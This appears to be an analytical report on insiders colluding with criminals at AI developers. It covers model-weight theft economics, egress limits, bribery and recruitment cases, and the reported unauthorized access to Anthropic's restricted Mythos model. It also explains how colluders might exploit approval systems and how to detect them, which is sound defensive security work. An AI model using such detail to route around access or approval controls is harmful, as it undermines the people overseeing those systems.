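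Running the model can cost little per answer. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing costs less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes. (RAND also gives the figure as $0.0065 per word, but must mean per thousand words.) At that rate, the $60 monthly price of a Jet Night subscription would pay for about 12 million tokens, or nine million words.

The thief would first need hardware to run the model, however. He would need 14 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold the 1.05-terabyte model, and more to serve many users at once. Most individual criminals could not afford that, but a syndicate with a budget of $1 million could. The hardware requirement would therefore deter someone who buys a cheap subscription but not a group capable of stealing the weights.

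Criminals can already run open-weight models without monitoring and train away their refusals, so how much a stolen model would help them depends on how much more it can do than the best free one. Open-weight models tend to lag behind the leading closed ones by months. That lag hardly matters for writing fraudulent emails in good English, but it matters more for difficult work such as finding unknown flaws in software. According to SiliconANGLE, Google's May report documented the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build a working attack on a previously unknown flaw. Criminals who can do that with the models already available to them could probably do more with a better, unmonitored one.

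The lag also affects how strict an egress limit has to be. Suppose open-weight models catch up in six months. At 1 gigabyte a day, a thief would need 1,050 days to copy the weights, and by then he could download a better model for free. Even a limit of 5.8 gigabytes a day would make the theft last about six months, by which time the stolen model would have little advantage left for misuse. A developer that finds 1 gigabyte a day unworkable could therefore allow several times as much and still get most of the benefit. This reasoning fails if open-weight models stop keeping up, because the stolen weights would then stay valuable for much longer.

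The harm also depends on whether the thief keeps the weights or publishes them. A gang that keeps them will probably use them for fraud and hacking, which it already knows how to do. If it publishes them, people who want to do something worse can use them too, and the developer can't close their accounts or withdraw the model. Paying an extortionist who threatens to publish the weights would help fund more crime, as it does with any stolen file. But if the model is dangerous and the developer refuses to pay, publication could harm other people as well as the developer.

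## How do outsiders get employees to help them?

Criminals who can't break into a company can look for help from someone who works there. They have bribed, threatened and tricked employees, and some outsiders have got themselves hired under false names. The best-documented cases come from outside the AI industry. There is no publicly proven case of a criminal group recruiting someone who works for an AI developer. But a Google engineer took AI secrets for his own business, and a contractor's access reportedly helped a group of hobbyists use a restricted Anthropic model.

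### Bribed support staff at Coinbase

On 11 May 2025 Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, received an email from someone who claimed to have customers' account information and internal documents, and who wanted money to keep them private. Coinbase (2025) said criminals had persuaded a small group of overseas support agents, with cash offers, to copy data on less than 1 percent of its monthly transacting users.

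The agents needed no technical skill, because looking up customers was their job. They reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year, according to Molly White, who writes a newsletter about the technology industry. A bribe large enough to change an agent's life would have been small compared with the $20 million that the criminals demanded, which would have paid 4,000 such agents for a year.

Coinbase refused to pay and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction. It also promised to reimburse customers whom the criminals had tricked into sending them money. Weiss and Roberts (2025) put the number of affected customers in the tens of thousands and the possible cost to the company at up to $400 million.

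Paganini's *Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt* (2025) reports that the company had already detected improper access by support staff in earlier months and dismissed those involved. Dismissing one bribed agent does little to stop a gang that can bribe another. In December 2025, Coinbase's chief executive announced that police in India had arrested a former agent, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

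### The CrowdStrike insider

Criminals have found help inside a security company as well as among poorly paid support agents who work far from head office. In November 2025 Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters published screenshots of internal systems at CrowdStrike, whose products protect other companies from hackers. CrowdStrike said it had dismissed an insider the month before for sharing pictures of his screen (Paganini, 2025, *CrowdStrike denies breach after insider sent internal screenshots to hackers*). It said nobody had compromised its systems and its customers had remained protected.

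The hackers' account is less certain. Unit 42 reports that ShinyHunters, which it calls Bling Libra, confirmed agreeing to pay the insider $25,000 for access to CrowdStrike's network, but the price comes only from the hackers. Expert Insights' *CrowdStrike Fires Insider After Screenshots Sold To Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters* reports their claims that they did pay and that they bought login cookies as well as screenshots. CrowdStrike referred the case to the police but didn't say whether the man was an employee, a contractor or a partner.

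The hackers had also claimed that they got in through Gainsight, a software supplier. CrowdStrike called that claim false, Information Age reports. The insider had already lost his job by then, so the hackers can't have been trying to protect his access. More likely they wanted a purchase to look like a break-in. If other gangs do the same, some attacks that the public blames on software flaws may have involved an insider.

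### An offer to a BBC reporter

Most people who receive such an offer never talk about it, but Joe Tidy, who reports on cybercrime for the BBC, described his in *'You'll never need to work again'*. In July 2025, someone calling himself Syndicate sent him an unsolicited message offering 15 percent of any ransom in return for access to his PC. The offer later rose to 25 percent. The sender claimed to represent Medusa, a ransomware group that has hit more than 300 victims in four years, according to NDTV's *Criminals Offer Reporter 'Life-Changing' Money To Hack BBC*.

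Tidy consulted a senior editor and pretended to be interested. The gang wanted his login credentials to enter the BBC's network, Dataconomy (2025) reports. The gang suggested that the BBC didn't pay him much and that he could retire to the Bahamas. It also promised a deposit of half a bitcoin, then worth about $55,000, according to Red Hot Cyber.

The deposit reduced the risk that the employee would get nothing. The victim might refuse to pay the ransom, or the gang might keep all the money, and the employee couldn't sue. Offering a percentage still suits the gang because it requires no money in advance, so criminals with little cash can make a large offer to someone whose salary they could never match.

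When Tidy stalled, login requests flooded his phone, according to TechRadar. The gang evidently hoped that he would approve one by accident or to make the requests stop. He gave the gang nothing, and the BBC cut off his access to its systems as a precaution.

The gang chose a poor target, because a reporter who covers cybercrime is unusually likely to recognise the approach and publish it. This suggests that the gang either did little research or wrote to many people. If it wrote to many, one employee's refusal is weak evidence that it failed to recruit somebody else.

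### Lapsus$ advertises for help

In March 2022 Lapsus$ publicly advertised on Telegram for employees at telephone companies, large software and games companies, call centres and hosting firms. It gave Microsoft, Apple and IBM as examples. The group said it wanted an employee to give it a way into the network, and was not looking for data.

Microsoft, one of the group's victims that year, said that a paid accomplice had to either hand over his password and approve the login request when the criminals used it, or install software that let them control his work computer. Microsoft found that the group had got into some organisations by paying employees of those organisations or of their suppliers. The journalist Brian Krebs reported that a leading member had earlier offered telephone company workers up to $20,000 a week.

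A public advertisement can reach an angry employee whom a gang would never have found otherwise. It also warns every company it names and lets the police answer it. Lapsus$ seems to have cared little about these risks. A London jury later found that two teenagers had taken part in its attacks.

### Threats and tricks

Threats of violence are rarer. In 2023 Microsoft reported that Scattered Spider had occasionally phoned or texted employees, quoted their home addresses and relatives' names, and threatened to hurt them unless they gave up their work passwords.

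Coercion can also start with a bribe. An employee who sells one screenshot gives the buyer proof of a crime, and the buyer can threaten to send it to his employer unless he helps again. A company could encourage him to come forward by promising leniency to anyone who confesses early, but this would make a first bribe seem less risky. Employees who have been threatened but have done nothing wrong are an easier case, and the company should make clear that they can report the threat without losing their jobs.

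Criminals can also deceive employees, which requires neither money nor a hold over them. ShinyHunters' phone calls and the counterfeit login pages sent to support staff both depended on employees believing they were doing their jobs. Other criminals exploit employees' hopes of finding a better job. In a North Korean campaign that researchers call Contagious Interview, fake recruiters ask software developers to complete a coding test that contains malware. AI engineers are probably good targets for this because they hear from so many real recruiters.

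### Workers hired under false names

Instead of recruiting an employee, an outsider can get hired. North Korea has placed thousands of IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies, using stolen or borrowed identities. The scheme usually needs an accomplice in the country where the employer is based. The employer mails a laptop to the accomplice's address, and the worker controls it from abroad so that he appears to be working from that address.

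One such accomplice, Christina Chapman of Arizona, received a sentence of eight and a half years in July 2025. Prosecutors said her scheme placed workers at 309 American businesses, including a Silicon Valley technology company, and brought in more than $17 million.

These workers serve a state, but like organised criminals, they mainly want money. Many want only the salary, and some do the work competently for months. The FBI warned in January 2025 that others had copied their employers' code and, once discovered, threatened to release it unless they were paid.

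In June 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges over a scheme in which someone abroad used a remote worker's laptop to reach restricted technical files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. No similar case at a developer of frontier models seems to have become public.

Companies that supply training data may be more exposed to the scheme than AI developers, because they hire large numbers of remote experts for short projects. A company can make the scheme much harder by meeting each new worker in person, or by handing over the laptop only to someone who matches the passport. These checks are difficult for a supplier that needs, for example, forty radiologists from a dozen countries within days.

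### Linwei Ding and Google

The clearest court case about an insider at an AI company involves Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. His work gave him access to confidential information about the chips, networks and software in Google's AI supercomputers. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he began uploading files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

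Ding wanted to use the material in business. Rongshu, a young Chinese company, offered to make him its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large AI models. He did not tell Google about either company. In a document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

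A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Chhabria let the trade-secret convictions stand. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, with a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. The sentencing guidelines had recommended six months at most.

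Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

Ding apparently expected to profit by building a business. He did not collude with organised crime. No gang paid or threatened him, and he made no ransom demand. It isn't clear that another company asked him to take the files, because Mint reports that Rongshu offered him a job several months after the uploads began.

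A smaller part of the case does look like collusion between insiders. While Ding was in China promoting Zhisuan, he had an intern use his Google badge so that he would seem to be at the office. This meets the definition only if the intern knew why Ding wanted it done. The intern may have thought he was doing a colleague a harmless favour, and a criminal's accomplice could ask for help in the same way.

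Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the August ruling as calling Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", though at sentencing the judge called it a "systematic, brazen effort". These descriptions could both be fair, since someone can be persistent and clumsy. The first is bad news for employers because it means an insider doesn't need to be good at stealing. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers argued that many employees and contractors could see much of what he took. That failed as a defence, but if it is true, many other people could have stolen much of the same material.

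### xAI and Xuechen Li

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of taking secrets about its Grok chatbot to a new job at OpenAI. The following month it also sued OpenAI, claiming that several former employees had taken confidential information, including source code, when they moved there.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI try again, then dismissed it for good on 15 June. According to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, she found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him.

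That ruling doesn't settle whether Li took anything, which is the subject of xAI's separate suit against him. Even if xAI's accusations against him are all true, he took secrets to a competitor that was hiring him. Unlike a gang, a rival employer has lawyers, assets and a reputation, and the victim can take it to court, so a legitimate company has good reason to tell new staff to leave their old files behind.

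### The contractor and Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A small group in a private Discord channel reportedly got access the same day. Bloomberg reported this two weeks later, after the group gave it screenshots and a live demonstration.

One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic, but reports differ on how much this person did. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used the contractor's login credentials. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports more cautiously that the contractor appears to have helped at least in part, and emphasises that the group guessed the model's web address. The accounts could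 both be true if the group used the contractor's login to get into a supplier's system and the guessed address to find the model there.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the guess drew on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor. If so, the Mercor theft did expose something useful about at least one customer. A naming convention seems too trivial to protect, and the group could not have used it without someone's access.

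Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that the access went beyond that environment or affected its core systems. No outcome of the investigation appears to be public, so the account of the contractor's role still comes from Bloomberg's reporting.

If the contractor knowingly let the others in, this was collusion, but it wasn't organised crime. The members described themselves as curious, and they reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. They could send the model requests but had no copy of its weights, so Anthropic could shut them out once it identified the access they were using.

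A gang could have used the same route, though. David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, said that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. If, hypothetically, 5,000 people had access and each had a one in 10,000 chance of lending it to an outsider during the year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 39 percent. Choosing the companies carefully doesn't help much, because the risk depends on how many people there have access.

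### Why the lack of cases is only weak evidence

Criminals may have recruited AI company staff without anyone outside finding out. Coinbase and CrowdStrike both caught and dismissed insiders before the public heard about them. CrowdStrike confirmed the dismissal after the hackers posted the screenshots, and Coinbase described its bribed agents after the ransom demand. An AI company that dismissed a bribed employee might have no reason to announce it if the gang never published anything.

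Still, gangs tend to publicize their thefts, as TeamPCP did when it advertised Mistral's code. If they were regularly buying help from AI developers' staff, some cases would probably have become public by now. This suggests that such recruitment is rare or new, but it doesn't show that it has never happened.

### Are AI staff likelier targets than support workers?

Pay is the most obvious difference between support agents and AI engineers. The $25,000 that hackers say they agreed to pay an insider at CrowdStrike would be five years' income for a support agent who earns $5,000 a year. An AI engineer with a $500,000 salary earns that much in less than three weeks. Offering the engineer five years' salary would cost $2.5 million, well above the $1 million that RAND budgets for a criminal syndicate's whole operation.

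Offering employees a share of the ransom weakens this protection. Fifteen percent of a $20 million ransom is $3 million, which would interest many well-paid people if they believed they would get it. But if the company has a one in five chance of paying, the offer is worth $600,000 on average, before accounting for the risk of being cheated, going to prison or losing a career. Most engineers would do better to keep their jobs. Many also own stock in the company, so a damaging theft would cost them money.

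Highly paid employees can be corrupted too. Peter Williams, a former executive at the American defence company L3Harris, pleaded guilty in 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets after selling hacking tools to a Russian broker. Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026) reports that the US later imposed sanctions on people and companies for acquiring and distributing such tools. Williams resembles an AI engineer more than a Coinbase agent does, because he had specialised secrets and needed a specialised buyer.

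Support workers have less access than engineers, but often enough for what a gang wants. Customer records alone can support an extortion demand, and a gang like Lapsus$ wants only a first foothold in the network. An engineer's access matters to a gang that is after code or weights, or that needs someone to raise the limit on data leaving the network. Few gangs have shown that kind of ambition, and restricted interfaces to the weights would make even a bribed engineer less useful to them.

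Security staff have good reason to worry about contractors, who often have real access to a company's systems without an employee's salary, shares or much attachment to the company. Someone outside the company may also have vetted them. AI developers rely on outside firms for customer support, training data and testing, and may not know the names of everyone who does this work.

Public profiles help a gang choose which employee to target. AI researchers sign papers, give talks and describe their work online, so an outsider can often tell who trains models and who runs the servers. Support workers also name their employers online, but a gang has little need to choose among them because any of several hundred will do. Public visibility therefore raises the risk more for specialists, though their risk is low to begin with.

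Grievances are harder to compare. Contractors who lose work without warning, as some of Mercor's reportedly did, have an obvious reason to be angry. Engineers also fall out with their employers over credit, money or the safety of what they are building, but someone who thinks a model is too dangerous to release is unlikely to sell it to criminals.

These differences make support workers and contractors the more likely targets, at AI companies as elsewhere, but a bribed engineer with access to the weights could do far more damage. It makes sense for companies to put the strictest technical controls around the few people with that access, and to put much of their effort into pay, vetting and training for the kinds of workers gangs have recruited, including those employed by suppliers.

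### Whistleblowing is not collusion

A whistleblower reveals confidential information to expose wrongdoing or danger, usually by telling someone with the power or duty to act, such as a regulator. An insider who colludes with criminals helps them profit. Both may copy documents and hide this from their managers, so secrecy alone doesn't distinguish them.

Payment does not distinguish employees who help criminals from whistleblowers either. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives successful whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties it collects in large cases, which is close to the share that Medusa's supposed representative offered Tidy. But the gang's money comes from threatening the victim, not from a penalty for breaking the law.

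What the person takes and who receives it are better guides. An engineer who thinks his company has hidden a failed safety test needs to show a regulator the results and perhaps some emails. He doesn't need the model's weights or customers' passwords. Taking much more than the complaint requires weakens his case, but it doesn't prove he is working for criminals. A frightened person may copy everything in a hurry.

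One difficult case would be an employee who gives source code to a journalist because he sincerely believes the public should see how a model works. That could break his contract and harm the company's customers without involving any criminal group. If he posted the weights online for the same reason, criminals could use them whatever he intended.

Companies have a reason to blur the distinction, because calling a critic an insider threat is an easy way to discredit him. Blurring it is also likely to make security worse, because employees who see a colleague punished for raising a concern may stop reporting things, including the stranger's offer of 15 percent. A company can reduce this risk by sending complaints about its conduct to people outside the security team, and by telling staff which outside authorities they may contact without permission.

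## What are the signs of collusion, and how far can they be trusted?

Signs of collusion can help a company decide where to look, but they rarely prove that an employee is helping criminals. Colluders and honest employees both open files, approve requests and change settings. Colluders are also rare, so even an accurate test will mostly flag innocent people.

### Where the lists of signs come from

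*Defining Insider Threats*, a web page by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes a collusive threat as one or more insiders working with an outsider to compromise an organisation. The outsiders are often cybercriminals who recruit staff for fraud, theft of intellectual property or espionage. Two employees who steal together without an outsider don't fit this definition, but they would leave many of the same signs.

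In September 2026 CISA revised its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* for the first time since 2020. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the new material covers remote work, departures on bad terms, and AI used to deceive employees. CISA also wants the guide to teach employees which behaviour may signal a risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Deception makes colluders harder to identify, because an employee who obeys a faked video call from his boss may do exactly what a bribed employee would do.

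Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme have collected insider cases since 2001. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) is based on more than 3,000 of them. It lists the five most common stressors (events that put the insider under pressure) and the five most common kinds of worrying behaviour.

| Stressor | Cases | Behaviour | Cases |
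| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dismissal | 375 | Went to work for a competitor | 89 |
| Resignation | 245 | Disgruntled | 57 |
| Change of position | 55 | Suspicious foreign travel | 55 |
| Merger or acquisition | 43 | Financial conflict of interest | 53 |
| New financial problems | 33 | Theft of physical property | 50 |

These counts don't show how well any of the signs predicts a crime, because every case in the collection ended in a conviction or a finding of liability, which leaves no innocent employees for comparison. Suppose 500 of a company's 5,000 employees resign in a year, including its only two thieves. Thieves would then make up only 0.4 percent of the people who resigned, even though every thief did. The counts also don't show whether a dismissal came before the offence or because of it.

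In a 2015 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers suggested a more careful way to use such signs. Their critical-path model describes a sequence of stages, with the risk rising as they accumulate. A person with some predisposition, such as a history of breaking rules, comes under stress at work or at home. He begins to behave in ways that worry his colleagues, and his employer makes matters worse by ignoring the behaviour or punishing it clumsily.

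The whole sequence should be better evidence than any one stage, because many people have money trouble but far fewer go through every stage. The last stage also involves something the employer can change. But this model, too, was developed from studies of known offenders, and it fits a resentful employee better than a bribed one, since a support agent who accepts a stranger's cash offer may have had no grievance and a perfect record.

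### Signs of one insider

#### Unusual access or copying

An employee who opens files unrelated to his job, or copies far more than usual, may be stealing, but more often his work has changed. He might be starting a new project, moving data to new servers, or fixing an outage overnight. He may also have permission that the monitoring system doesn't record. For example, SecureWorld reports that CISA's acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception.

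Carelessness is another common explanation. In research cited alongside CISA's revision, 77 percent of organisations had lost data through insiders in the previous 18 months. Carl Windsor, head of security at Fortinet, told SecureWorld that most such losses come from routine negligence, such as emailing a file to the wrong address. Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust said that AI agents can also expose data without anyone intending it, and that companies give them broad and often permanent permissions.

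Copying is still the sign most closely tied to theft, since a thief has to get the files out. In the CERT cases, the most common methods were email (141 cases), removable media (90), paper (80), the web (61) and speech (42). A system that watches only the network would miss paper and speech, which make up 122 of those 414 entries.

Gardner and colleagues recommend establishing a baseline of normal behaviour for each network and its users. A baseline helps reveal sudden changes, but an employee who copies a little every day can make the theft look normal. Linwei Ding uploaded Google's files for almost a year. The destination of the files may therefore be a better sign than the amount copied, because few jobs require anyone to send source code to a personal account.

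#### Unexplained money

If an employee spends more than their salary can explain, the money might be a bribe from a gang, but it might also come from an inheritance, a partner's income or a sale of shares. Share sales are an especially likely explanation at an AI company that pays its staff partly in stock.

DISA's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2024 Insider Threat*, training material from the US Defense Information Systems Agency, lists both "unexplained or sudden affluence" and financial difficulties as possible indicators. The CERT counts give some support to financial difficulties, with 33 cases, but sudden wealth appears in neither of the top-five lists.

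Unexplained wealth is a late sign of collusion when the criminals pay an insider after they get what they want, and employers can't normally see their employees' bank accounts. A large bribe would be easier to notice if it went to a support agent earning $5,000 a year than to an engineer earning $500,000.

#### Undisclosed contacts

Some companies require staff to report outside work, approaches from strangers or certain foreign contacts. An employee who fails to report one of these may be hiding something worse, such as collusion. They may also have forgotten the rule, thought a conversation with a recruiter was too trivial to report, or wanted to keep a job search from their manager.

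The CERT researchers counted 55 cases of suspicious foreign travel and 89 people who went to work for a competitor. Both figures need care, because travel is easier to call suspicious once a court has convicted the traveller, and changing jobs is ordinary in the technology industry. Neither figure covers contact with criminal gangs, which recruit through private messages that an employer can't access. Most of the undisclosed contacts a company discovers will therefore not be with gangs.

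A paid role at another company is a stronger sign of collusion than a conversation, because it gives the employee a motive and usually leaves documents. Ding's undisclosed roles at two companies would have given Google good reason to check his uploads, but wouldn't have proved that he had taken anything.

#### Outsiders who know internal details

A stranger who knows the name of an unannounced project, or which employee approves transfers, may have an accomplice inside, but could instead have learned this from stolen emails, a former employee or a conference talk. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw employees accidentally revealing information in conversations and presentations as a major risk, so innocent leaks are probably common. The group that got into Anthropic's Mythos reportedly guessed its web address using information stolen from a supplier.

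Inside knowledge is stronger evidence of collusion when it is recent and few people had it. An organisation chart could have come from many sources. If an extortionist quotes a decision that four people made yesterday, the company has a short list of people and machines to check. Even then, the extortionist may have got the information through malware on one of the four laptops rather than from a colluding employee.

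A gang's claim to have an insider is weak evidence, because it is easy to make and can turn a victim's staff against one another during an attack. Gangs may also hide a real insider, as CrowdStrike's attackers did when they falsely blamed a supplier for access that an insider had given them.

### Signs of several people acting together

One person acting alone could produce all the signs described so far. Collusion between employees is harder to see because each may do only what their job allows. For example, one engineer might pause an alarm for maintenance, and another might copy a large file during the pause. Neither act looks strange until someone compares the two.

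#### Controls switched off around an event

If logging, alarms or copying limits stop working just before data leaves and start again soon afterwards, that suggests planning. If one person switched them off and another copied the data, the company has reason to suspect at least two people. An administrator with the access to do both could have acted alone.

Engineers also switch off controls for good reasons, such as faulty alarms or slow software. They are particularly likely to do it while moving large amounts of data, so an innocent migration can look like a theft. There seem to be no published figures on how often switched-off controls precede collusion compared with ordinary maintenance. The best way to distinguish collusion from maintenance is a record made beforehand, such as a maintenance request with a reason that somebody outside the team can check. A reason given only after the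 alarm is much less convincing.

#### Approvals between the same people

Two colluders can approve each other's requests, so their names will keep appearing together in approval records. But so will the names of two honest people who work on the same system, share a time zone or answer messages quickly. If staff choose their own approvers, these repeated pairings will be common. CERT's published lists don't include repeated pairings as a sign of collusion, and there is no good evidence of how well they predict it.

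Repeated approvals between the same two people are more suspicious if they are unusually fast or involve requests outside either person's normal work. A lack of refusals could also be a sign of collusion. An approver who refuses one in ten requests from everyone else and none from one colleague may simply trust that colleague, but a third person should review some of those requests.

#### Too many pairs to check

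Searching a whole company for suspicious pairs of employees can produce many false alarms. A company with 5,000 employees has almost 12.5 million possible pairs, so a test that wrongly flagged only one pair in 100,000 would still flag about 125 innocent pairs. Fifty approvers make only 1,225 pairs, so the same test would probably flag none of the innocent ones. It makes sense to look for this kind of collusion mainly among the few people whose combined access could do serious damage.

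### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose that 2 of a company's 5,000 employees are colluding with criminals, and that the company has a test that flags 90 percent of colluders and 1 percent of innocent employees. On average, the test will flag 1.8 colluders and about 50 innocent employees, so only about 3.5 percent of the employees it flags will be colluders.

Anyone the test flags is more than 96 percent likely to be innocent, because the company has about 2,500 innocent employees for every colluder. A manager who knows that the test clears 99 percent of innocent people may wrongly conclude that a flagged person is 99 percent likely to be guilty.

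A second test can make the flags much more reliable. If it is as good as the first and independent of it, the two tests together will flag 1.62 colluders and 0.5 innocent people on average, so about 76 percent of the flags will be right. But the pair will miss 19 percent of colluders, while the first test alone misses 10 percent.

Independence here means that an innocent person who fails the first test is no more likely than any other innocent person to fail the second. Real signs are seldom independent, because one innocent cause can produce several. An engineer who moves a model to a new data centre copies a lot of data, works at night, pauses some alarms and asks the same colleague for every approval. An investigator could count four signs, but they all come from one migration. A divorce can likewise bring money trouble, odd hours and a short temper.

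The next table shows what happens when the second test tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

| Tests | Innocent people flagged | Colluders flagged | Flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One test | 50 | 1.8 | 3.5% |
| Two independent tests | 0.5 | 1.62 | 76% |
| Second test also flags 10% of the innocent people who failed the first | 5 | 1.62 | 24% |
| Second test also flags 50% of them | 25 | 1.62 | 6% |

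The second check should therefore test the most likely innocent explanation. After an alert about copying, asking the project's manager whether anyone had planned a migration is more useful than checking whether the engineer also worked late.

All of these figures are optimistic. Nobody could confirm that the test catches 90 percent of colluders without already knowing who all the colluders are. A company with no colluders would also get about 50 flags, and it could not tell from the number that they were all false. If the company repeated the test every month and the errors fell on different people each time, it would flag about 570 innocent employees at least once in a year. More likely, the test would keep flagging the same innocent people, such as the engineers who do the migrations.

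Aviv Nahum, who runs the insider-risk company Above Security, told SecureWorld that companies need a continuous understanding of how staff behave, because most reconstruct events only after the personnel or legal department raises a concern. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but he is right that a company that starts late may discover the theft only after the files have gone. Continuous monitoring also keeps producing false alarms, so it only helps a company that has people to check them.

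### What a second approver can prevent

Under two-person control, a second authorised person must approve a sensitive action. The company doesn't have to work out in advance who is dishonest. A lone thief has to get a colleague to approve his request, and so does an outsider who has stolen one employee's password.

Two colluders are a harder case. Suppose two of the 50 people who can approve requests are colluding. When one makes a request, the system picks an approver at random from the other 49, so the accomplice has a 1 in 49 chance of getting it, or about 2 percent. If the colluder makes 20 such requests, the chance that at least one reaches the accomplice is 1 − (48/49)²⁰, or about 34 percent.

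If a requester with an accomplice can choose his approver, he will choose the accomplice, and the approval requirement won't stop them. Many approval systems let people choose because a colleague on the same project can judge the request fastest. A company can keep that advantage by requiring two approvals, one from a chosen expert and one from someone picked at random.

#### Refused requests

The 34 percent figure applies only if the colluder can keep trying after a refusal. If every honest approver refuses his requests and reports the refusal to the security team, and the team stops him after the first report, he has one chance and his probability of success falls back to about 2 percent. If approvers report only half of their refusals, the probability is about 4 percent, even with no limit on his requests.

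Security staff also need to see withdrawn requests. Otherwise a colluder could cancel each request that went to an honest approver and try again until one went to his accomplice, without anyone refusing him.

Most refused requests will be innocent, since people fill in forms badly and ask for more access than they need. Reporting a refusal should therefore be routine and carry no accusation, or approvers will grant requests to avoid trouble.

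#### Careless approvals and small shifts

Honest approvers who don't read the requests may be a bigger weakness than an accomplice. If they approve one improper request in ten and there is also an accomplice among the approvers, a single improper request has about a 12 percent chance of approval, and the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is about 92 percent. Without the accomplice, that chance would still be 88 percent. A company in that position would gain more by getting approvers to read the requests than by looking for colluders among them.

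The number of people on duty matters too. If only three approvers work at night and two of them are colluding, a random draw picks the accomplice half the time. The company can hold the most sensitive requests until morning or send them to approvers in another time zone, but some repairs can't wait. An emergency override lets those repairs go ahead, but a colluder can abuse it by declaring an emergency, so somebody who wasn't on the shift should review every use.

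Random assignment also makes approval clusters more informative. If an engineer makes 200 requests in a year, each of his 49 colleagues should handle about four. If one of them has handled 20, it is very unlikely to be luck, and the company should check whether somebody has tampered with the draw or selectively withdrawn requests.

None of this works if one administrator can change the list of approvers or switch off the rule. Changes to the approval system also need approval from a second person, preferably someone who doesn't work for that administrator.

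### What to do about a sign

When an alert arrives, the company doesn't know whether it has found an accomplice, a mistake or a stolen password. Rex Booth, head of security at the identity-management company SailPoint, told SecureWorld that these are "incredibly difficult" to tell apart when the account is legitimate. The company's first steps should therefore make sense in all three cases.

#### Preserve the records

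Many systems delete their logs after a few weeks, so an investigator should promptly copy the relevant logs, approvals, messages and door records to a place that neither the suspect nor a possible accomplice can alter. If the sign suggests collusion, the investigator should also preserve the records of whoever approved the request or changed the controls. The investigator should note who collected each record and when, because a court may ask whether anyone could have tampered with it.

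#### Limit access quietly

If the company suspends one engineer's account, he and anyone working with him will learn that it has noticed something. The company can instead let the whole team's access expire in a routine review, or tighten the limit on outgoing data for everyone. These steps reduce the possible damage without singling anybody out.

If valuable files are leaving the company, it should stop the transfer at once, even if that warns the accomplices. It can keep watching in secret only if the files can't get out in the meantime.

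#### Involve legal and personnel staff

Gardner and colleagues describe insider risk as work for several departments, including management, personnel, lawyers, physical security and IT. Personnel staff may know that an employee changed jobs last week or is in a dispute with his manager. Lawyers can say which messages the company may read, which depends on the country and the contract. On 28 January 2026, CISA published separate guidance on assembling a team from several departments, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

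Few people should know about the suspicion, since an accomplice could be among them. The suspect's manager is a particular problem because he is often the best person to explain the behaviour and may have approved it. Investigators can ask him about data transfers across the whole project without naming the suspect.

#### Don't accuse anyone on one indicator

At the odds in the example above, a company that accused everyone its first test flagged would make about 28 false accusations for every correct one. A company can lose a good employee by making a false accusation. It can also give someone who had done nothing wrong the kind of grievance that Shaw and Sellers describe.

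A neutral question about the work is often enough to clear up a suspicious transfer. Asked "What was Tuesday's transfer for?", an honest engineer might produce the migration plan behind it in a minute. If two people might be colluding, investigators should preserve both sets of records before questioning either person, and then talk to them separately.

The company should record how each case ended, including when it found an innocent explanation. It could then work out how often each kind of alert is wrong at that company, which it can't learn from the CERT collection. If an investigation clears an employee, the company should restore his access and not count the alert against him next time.

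### Objections to watching staff

#### Privacy

Monitoring for collusion means watching thousands of people to find perhaps two. Some lists of indicators also cover employees' private lives. DISA's includes divorce, the death of a spouse and untreated mental illness. DISA suggests referring people to counselling, which is humane, but employees who think grief makes them suspects may keep it to themselves.

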